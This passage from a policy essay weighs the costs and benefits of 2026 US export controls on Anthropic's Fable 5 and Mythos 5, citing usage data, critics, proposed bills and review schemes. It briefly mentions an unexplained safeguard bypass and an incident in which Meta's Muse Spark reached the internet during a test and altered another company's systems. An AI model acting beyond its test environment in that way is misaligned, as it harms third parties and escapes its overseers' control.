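| Duration of the restriction | 1 month | 5 months |
| Cost at $6 million a month | $6 million | $30 million |
| Net result | $4 million loss | $30 million gain |

In the first case, an equal model already exists, and misusers lose only the three days they need to set it up. Even if they all stop for those three days, the benefit is close to zero.

In the second case, the restriction does well because the harm it prevents each month, *m* × (1 − *s*), is larger than its monthly cost, *c*. A long lag isn't enough by itself, because the total cost also grows with every month. With these numbers, the restriction is worthwhile if less than 70% of the misuse continues. At 80%, it loses $2 million a month, so a longer lag increases the total loss.

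The date the government lifts the restriction also matters. After the fifth month, the restriction brings no further benefit, but its costs continue. If officials took another five months to notice the substitute, the extra $30 million in costs would cancel the whole gain.

The formula assumes that people who switch to a worse model do as much harm as before, and this assumption understates the benefit of a restriction. If the 40% who switch do only half as much harm, the effective value of *s* is 0.2 and the benefit rises to $80 million.

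A more serious problem is that the formula counts postponed attacks as prevented. A gang that can't break into a company in June may well do so in November with the new substitute, unless the company has repaired the weakness by then. Some harm is prevented for good, because a gang can carry out only a limited number of attacks a month. But if all of it were postponed, and defenders had repaired half of the weaknesses by the fifth month, the true benefit would be $30 million, which barely covers the cost.

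The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether defenders keep the model. If they lose it too, they repair fewer weaknesses during the delay, and attacks they would have prevented go ahead. Suppose defenders with the model would have prevented $15 million of harm a month from other attackers. Losing it raises the monthly cost from $6 million to $21 million, which is more than the restriction could prevent even if no misuser switched.

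### Where did users go in June?

Nobody has published data on what misusers did when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline, so *s* is unknown, though there is some evidence about ordinary customers.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked the GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Claude's programming tool can label each pull request with the model that helped. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these developers' Claude-labelled pull requests listed it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still online.

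So these users switched almost immediately, but to a weaker model from the same company, which presumably took little more than a change of settings. Someone trying to misuse AI who made the same switch would still have faced Anthropic's monitoring.

In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of the labelled pull requests named it. That may understate how many people returned, because about a third of those pull requests didn't name any model, mostly due to one developer's custom label, and Anthropic was limiting how much subscribers could use Fable 5.

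Hua could not observe whether developers switched to other companies' models. The share of the developers' pull requests with a Claude label rose from 6.7% before Fable 5's launch to 16.5% just after it, then fell back to 6.7% during the suspension. The fall therefore looks more like the end of a burst of enthusiasm than a mass departure from Claude.

The suspension also seems to have harmed these developers' work little. With access to Fable 5, the share of their pull requests merged (accepted into a project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Before, during and after the suspension, they opened about five pull requests a day. Merging is a weak test of quality, because developers approved almost all of their own work. Still, the result suggests that the order did little damage to everyday programming, though it is almost no evidence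 of the effect on security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, seem to show users moving to Chinese models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, calculates that Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers.

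I doubt that the order explains most of this.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and a cheap, capable new model would have gained users anyway. GLM's starting share was nearly 2%, not zero, based on the post's own daily figures for the older GLM-5.1. Anthropic's traffic in late June was 5.63 trillion tokens a week, still well above the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out.

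The move to Chinese models had also started months before June. According to Quartz (2026), companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February. Price is the obvious reason. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) lists a million output tokens at $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5.

Spending changed much less than traffic. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers another service of this kind, reports that open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for under 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending was 61%, and it was 65.1% in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Broader data from the payments company Ramp, cited by Fortune (2026), show that among businesses that pay for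 AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open models rose only from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

### Was the June order justified?

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the Amazon research, argued that defenders would lose most. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says defenders rely on the same abilities that alarmed officials, so no developer can remove them without making the model worse at protecting software. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for them.

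Moussouris also predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. For attacks on networks, her prediction came true with K3.1 Pro. But a lag of months is hard to reconcile with her claim that the controls did nothing to impede attackers, since the controls could have slowed anyone waiting for a substitute. Her argument about defenders is stronger because it holds even if no attackers switch, as long as the model was worth more to defenders than to attackers.

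Many of her colleagues agreed, and nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed the open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, feared a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Others worried that companies would remove useful abilities from future models to avoid similar controls. Moussouris says her fellow signatories hadn't read the research, so the number of signatures is poor evidence about the bypass, though it is good evidence of how much defenders valued these models.

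The loss to American defenders was apparently intentional. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick after receiving the letter and realised that both models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

Anthropic also objected more broadly that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way. This is a good argument against a rule that any bypass justifies a recall. But officials had in mind a narrower rule, covering only models at or above the level of Mythos. Developers could still release weaker models under that rule, although as the frontier advanced, it would cover every leading developer's next release.

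The officials' case is stronger if it rests on what the bypass could expose, not only on what it had exposed so far. A weak model with poor safeguards can expose only weak abilities, but a flaw in a strong model's safeguards might let the next person get much more out of it, so even a harmless bypass is a warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as isolated and was "overly confident" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

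Anthropic concedes part of this, since it expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. In the invented example, a 2% chance each month of a bypass that led to $1 billion of damage would add $20 million to the expected monthly harm and double *m*. The case for caution depends heavily on the real probability, which nobody knows.

But the same reasoning would have justified blocking Fable 5 before launch, when officials already knew its safeguards were imperfect. It would also have justified keeping the model offline in July, because its safeguards were still imperfect even with the new classifier. To explain why the model had to come down on 12 June in particular, officials needed evidence that the bypass was broader than Anthropic said, which they claimed to have but haven't published.

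The order may have done some good by forcing Anthropic to improve its safeguards. David Sacks called the problem serious but easy to resolve, in remarks quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. According to the official who spoke to Axios about the models' return, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, and the company then made more. That account is in tension with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers found even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, although testers can think safeguards are strong overall and still want a specific bypass fixed. If other models offered the same abilities, fixing this bypass prevented little harm. The changes would have done more good if they also blocked bypasses that nobody had found yet.

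Officials can fairly object that Anthropic was judging its own case, and a company that stands to lose its best product has a strong incentive to choose comparisons that favour it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI and said that the government assesses frontier models independently. It should, but an unpublished government assessment is no easier to check than a company's test that omits success rates.

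Critics also warned that the order would help China. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called it "a gift to China" while the United States was still selling China chips (Politis, *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*). Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected companies and governments to explore non-American models until Washington explained its criteria. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government's willingness to cut off all foreign use of the best American models showed that its decision makers no longer considered the strategy behind their AI export programme relevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

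The spending figures give little support to fears that customers would leave immediately, and 18 days was probably too short to drive them away. Governments and large companies choose suppliers over years, so any loss of trust would take longer to appear. Some of the lost business may also go to other American companies. Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences.

On the public evidence, the order on Fable 5 was hard to justify. Anthropic's comparison had gaps, but officials published nothing to contradict it, and the order cut off everyone's access to the model. The case for some restriction on Mythos 5 was stronger, because no other model matched it in June and officials suspected that people with ties to China had gained access to it. But cutting off every partner went further than was needed to address that suspicion, and two weeks later Commerce restored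 access for a list of approved organisations.

### Fairness between developers

Even an effective restriction can be unfair to the company it targets. CyberScoop points out that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and repairing flaws. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick what "principled distinctions" Commerce was drawing between models with overlapping abilities. Mythos's level of capability could be such a distinction, but only if the government said how it measured that level and applied the same standard to every company.

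Hostility between the administration and Anthropic made the unequal treatment look worse. According to the law firm Steptoe, Ball could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, which made the treatment of the two companies somewhat more equal. However, there was no public list of these organisations, and others had no way to apply.

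Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler presented the restriction as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

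Applying a restriction equally to every developer would make it more effective only in some cases. If the only good substitute is another American company's hosted model, extending the order to that model is fairer and also leaves misusers without a good alternative. If anyone can download the substitute, extending the order to every American company is still fairer to Anthropic, but misusers can still use the downloaded model and many more defenders lose their tools.

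## Which restrictions can still work once several developers have the capability?

A foreign developer can ignore an order sent to an American company, but it may still need American chips, and some of its users will rent American servers. So even if a government can't keep a capability scarce, it may be able to limit how widely people use it, or delay the next capability. The table compares the main options.

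| Restriction | Binds | Doesn't bind | Effect once an open-weight model catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named model | Its developer | Every other developer | Hardly any on misuse |
| Every model above a capability threshold | All developers within the government's reach | Foreign developers | Domestic developers still need permission, but misusers don't need their models |
| Vetted users only | Customers of the hosted model | Anyone who can run a substitute | None for that capability, but vetting can move to newer models |
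| Chips and cloud computing | Chip companies, cloud companies and their customers | People who already have chips or can get them elsewhere | Fewer copies running, slower training of the next model |
| Release of weights | Developers who haven't yet published | Foreign developers, people with copies | Too late for that capability |
| Agreement between states | Developers in the participating countries | Developers elsewhere, people with copies | Too late for that capability, but possible for the next |

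### One model or every model above a line

The June order's main advantage was speed. Commerce sent its letter about a day after Amazon's warning reached the White House, whereas a general rule would have taken months to write. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. The general point is probably right, but June is a poor example of it because nothing else matched Mythos 5 then, and Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had made a series of commitments.

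A threshold treats developers more equally, because the same rule applies to any company whose model reaches it. If the threshold is public, companies also know in advance which models the rule will cover. But a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology improves. American companies could eventually need permission to offer foreigners a capability that Moonshot gives away.

### Vetting the users

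Commerce's list of approved organisations let defenders regain access to Mythos 5 while the general public had to wait. Vetting users this way also keeps the model from American criminals, which a ban on foreigners does not. Vetting remains useful after an open-weight model catches up, because a developer can apply it to the next model. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, OpenAI had models that could complete a range that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed.

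The difficulty is deciding who goes on the list. Officials and Anthropic had already fallen out over about 50 recipients of Mythos that the government hadn't approved. A short list also leaves out many people who need the help, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software.

Companies can vet users without an export control. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and relying instead on the firms that provide access to models. This approach suits hosted models, including hosted open-weight models, but it doesn't restrict users who run a model privately.

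### Chips and cloud computing

Hardware controls still have some effect after a model's weights are published, because the weights are useless without machines to run them. They have little effect on a small group of attackers, who can rent enough chips to run one copy of K3.1 Pro. They matter more to someone who wants to run thousands of copies or train a new model.

It is unclear how much restrictions on computing power delay Chinese developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. The measured lag on hacking is only four to seven months, so either the founders are referring to something other than hacking or their companies make up for much of the shortage in other ways. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America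 Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. A government could accept that argument and still want controls for the few extra months they might provide.

Cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of chips and for what. The Biden administration proposed reporting rules for cloud services, but they never took effect.

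### Controls on weights before and after release

Khawam argues that export controls on weights work only at chokepoints. If so, the most obvious chokepoint is the period before release, when a single company holds the only copies. After release, the remaining chokepoints are the websites that distribute the weights and the hardware that runs them.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a ban could work at those later points too. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he notes that US law can reach Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which improves public safety even if outlaws evade it.

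The comparison with guns is limited because each gun has to be made and smuggled, while one person with a copy of the weights can supply any number of others. A ban would hinder casual misusers, and MacCarthy is right that this has some value. But it would do little to stop an intelligence agency with its own hardware, and law-abiding American companies would bear most of the burden. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities.

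Milder controls also have problems. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify users' identities, which would defeat the purpose of open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Washington can also use the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can't receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. A listing could make it harder for a developer to get chips for its next model. It wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading the current one, because the list only restricts what the company can receive.

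Any licence for publishing weights in the United States would also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set a precedent for such protections in Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, when it required a censor to act within a short fixed time, go to court to justify a ban, and carry the burden of proof there. In the 1999 ruling on encryption source code, an appeals court faulted the government's licensing rules partly for lacking similar safeguards, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

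The procedure behind the June order would be a bad starting point because it set no end date and left little room for judicial review. A licence with a time limit and judicial review could still be useful. If a government had 30 days to reach a decision and defend it in court, it would still be acting before publication, when a decision matters most.

### Agreement between states

If the next capable open-weight model comes from China, only the Chinese government can reliably stop its release, and it has some interest in doing so. According to Cheung and Wang, officials are converging on a system in which developers freely release basic models, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay in China. The draft export catalogue would give them the legal means.

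MacCarthy wrote in August that the United States and China were due to begin AI safety talks in September. He thinks they could cooperate on narrow technical problems such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they already do against online scam centres, while still disagreeing over chips. He also suggests requiring every model, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules in order to enter the US market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate.

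This is the only option in the table that could cover most developers near the frontier, but it is also the hardest to enforce. Each government could test whatever the other side's companies publish, but would have much more trouble finding out what they keep on their own servers. A deal reached after a dangerous model's release could apply only to later models.

### The voluntary review

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, took the threshold approach, at least on paper. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, which they would use to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". By 1 August, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before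 a release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Under the order, the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. A month is a substantial part of a four-month lead, though the developer can use the time to fix problems the testers find.

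Lawyers and commentators disagree about how voluntary the order's system is. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the system "voluntary in form" but points to the classified benchmarks and the review window that the government manages. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that doesn't cooperate has to worry about export controls.

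OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 supports MacCarthy's view. On 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI limited the model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Commerce had written to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate. Customers had no published standard for checking the government's choices.

The finished framework hasn't filled that gap. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that it exempts open-weight models made by American companies. MacCarthy understands the exemption to cover Chinese open-weight models too.

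MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were responding to officials who had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with the campaigners that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't think this means the models should be exempt from testing.

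His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed-weight version 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would mean giving up control of it. Under the exemption as reported, version 1.2 would avoid the review because of that plan.

The government can test what an open model is able to do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing it. Some defend the exemption by saying that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Testing without the safeguards is a better answer to this common defence than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. His answer is fairly weak because a company that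 hosts a model can watch for such attempts and close the account.

A White House group called the SI Force has since also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models in early December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

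| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government safety standards, and Commerce can block it |

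Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The bills would treat comparable models more equally than the June order did, because they regulate a class of models instead of one company's products. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, may be an exception, because it would have varied a developer's duties with its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Although size is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, it is a poor guide to what its models can do, because a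 small company could have a very capable model if it further trained a large open-weight one.

Hashim and colleagues describe no exemption for open-weight models in any of the three bills, and no provision that relaxes a requirement once a comparable model is public. If "release" includes publishing weights, the MONITOR Act would require an American open-weight developer to get approval before publishing, the only point at which a refusal could still keep the weights from spreading. Moonshot could keep publishing from Beijing unless the law also covered American hosts and cloud companies. American models would then still need approval even if anyone could download an equivalent.

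The SAFE AI Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs' office, describes these as targeted powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", within a system that includes due process. An order under these powers could still name a single model, as Lutnick's letter did, but would have a clearer legal basis.

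The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If open-weight models stayed as far behind closed models in hacking as they are now, then before those measures took effect they would match every model on sale the day the bill passed, and probably many of those released over the following year.

Even the power to block a model could change before any bill passes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. That draft would have combined the power with a duty of care for AI companies and overridden state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

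### Rules that allow for spread

Officials can give a restriction an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in place after it stops being useful. The control lapses unless they renew it, so they have to show that it still does some good, whereas under the foreign availability procedure companies generally have to make the case for removal. Given the current lag, an expiry date more than about four months away risks keeping a control in place well after a substitute is available.

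Officials could also retest the restricted model and the best alternatives at fixed intervals, using tasks, budgets and success criteria set when they imposed the control. If they did this every *T* months, and a substitute were equally likely to appear at any time, the control would outlast its purpose by an average of *T*/2 months plus testing time. With three-month intervals, the average would be six weeks before testing time. Officials can shorten this delay by also requiring a retest whenever someone releases a strong open-weight model.

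A third approach ties the threshold to the best open-weight model, as the withdrawn 2025 rule on weights did. Suppose a rule covers only models that score more than 200 points above the best open-weight model on CAISI's overall scale, a gap that corresponds to about 3.2 times the odds of success on any given task. With DeepSeek V4-Pro (800) as the reference, the threshold is 1,000. The rule then covers GPT-5.5 (1,260) but not Opus 4.6 (999), which is below the threshold by one point, well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 would no longer be covered once an open-weight model reached 1,060.

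A rule on hacking capability should use a hacking scale, and officials would need some way to handle borderline cases like Opus 4.6. A bigger worry is that the rule could give developers and governments a reason to release model weights. A company could free its own hosted model from the rule by publishing the weights of a slightly weaker one. A foreign government could get around an American control in the same way, by encouraging its developers to publish.

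Officials could reduce the first problem by reviewing open-weight releases too, which is another argument against the current exemption. They could also combine the moving threshold with a fixed one, so that a control applies only to models that are both dangerous in absolute terms and clearly better than any downloadable model. The fixed threshold would keep the rule from covering harmless models if open-weight developers fell far behind.

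### A control with a review every three months

If Commerce had kept its control on Mythos 5 after June but promised a review every three months, the first two reviews would have fallen on 12 September and 12 December 2026.

| Evidence available | 12 September | 12 December |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight challenger | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Complete attacks on a simulated network | K3: 1 of 10. Most capable US models: 6 or 7 of 10 | K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10. Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
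| Exploit development | K3: 32%. Leading US models: 76% | No published test of K3.1 Pro |
| Reasonable decision | Renew, with access for vetted defenders | End the control on network attacks, test exploit development quickly |

The two columns show how Kimi compared with American models at each date, but not how much it improved, because the network results come from different ranges.

In September the case for renewal would have been good. K3 was well behind on both kinds of task, and AISI's July estimate of the lag suggested that a model equal to Mythos 5 would arrive between early October and early January. But the reviewers should have been uneasy about restricting only Anthropic. On 1 September OpenAI had rated its Astra model at the Critical level for hacking, and a rule confined to Mythos 5 wouldn't have covered it.

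The reviewers could have dealt with Fable 5 much sooner. The dispute was about a particular bypass. By 30 June they would have had Anthropic's comparison with eight other models and CAISI's tests of the new classifier, and waiting until September would not have improved either.

The December review would have come 38 days after K3.1 Pro's weights were due. A rule requiring a retest within 30 days of Moonshot's 24 October announcement would have moved the decision up to 23 November. But the testers would have had to work faster than AISI, which took 45 days to publish its comparison.

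An expiry date could have turned out worse than the reviews. A four-month control would have lapsed on 12 October. Officials who looked at K3's results that day could have renewed the control in good faith until 12 February 2027, 100 days after K3.1 Pro's weights were due.

The June order might also have prevented the December test. AISI is a British government body, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI use Mythos 5. A restriction that depends on comparisons should exempt the laboratories that make them, including trusted foreign ones.

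That leaves exploit development, on which the December reviewers would have had no direct evidence about K3.1 Pro. If a control stays in place until someone proves that a substitute exists, Anthropic has to wait for a test it may not be able to arrange. A control that lapses without fresh evidence gives the government a reason to get the test done, and CAISI could run it.
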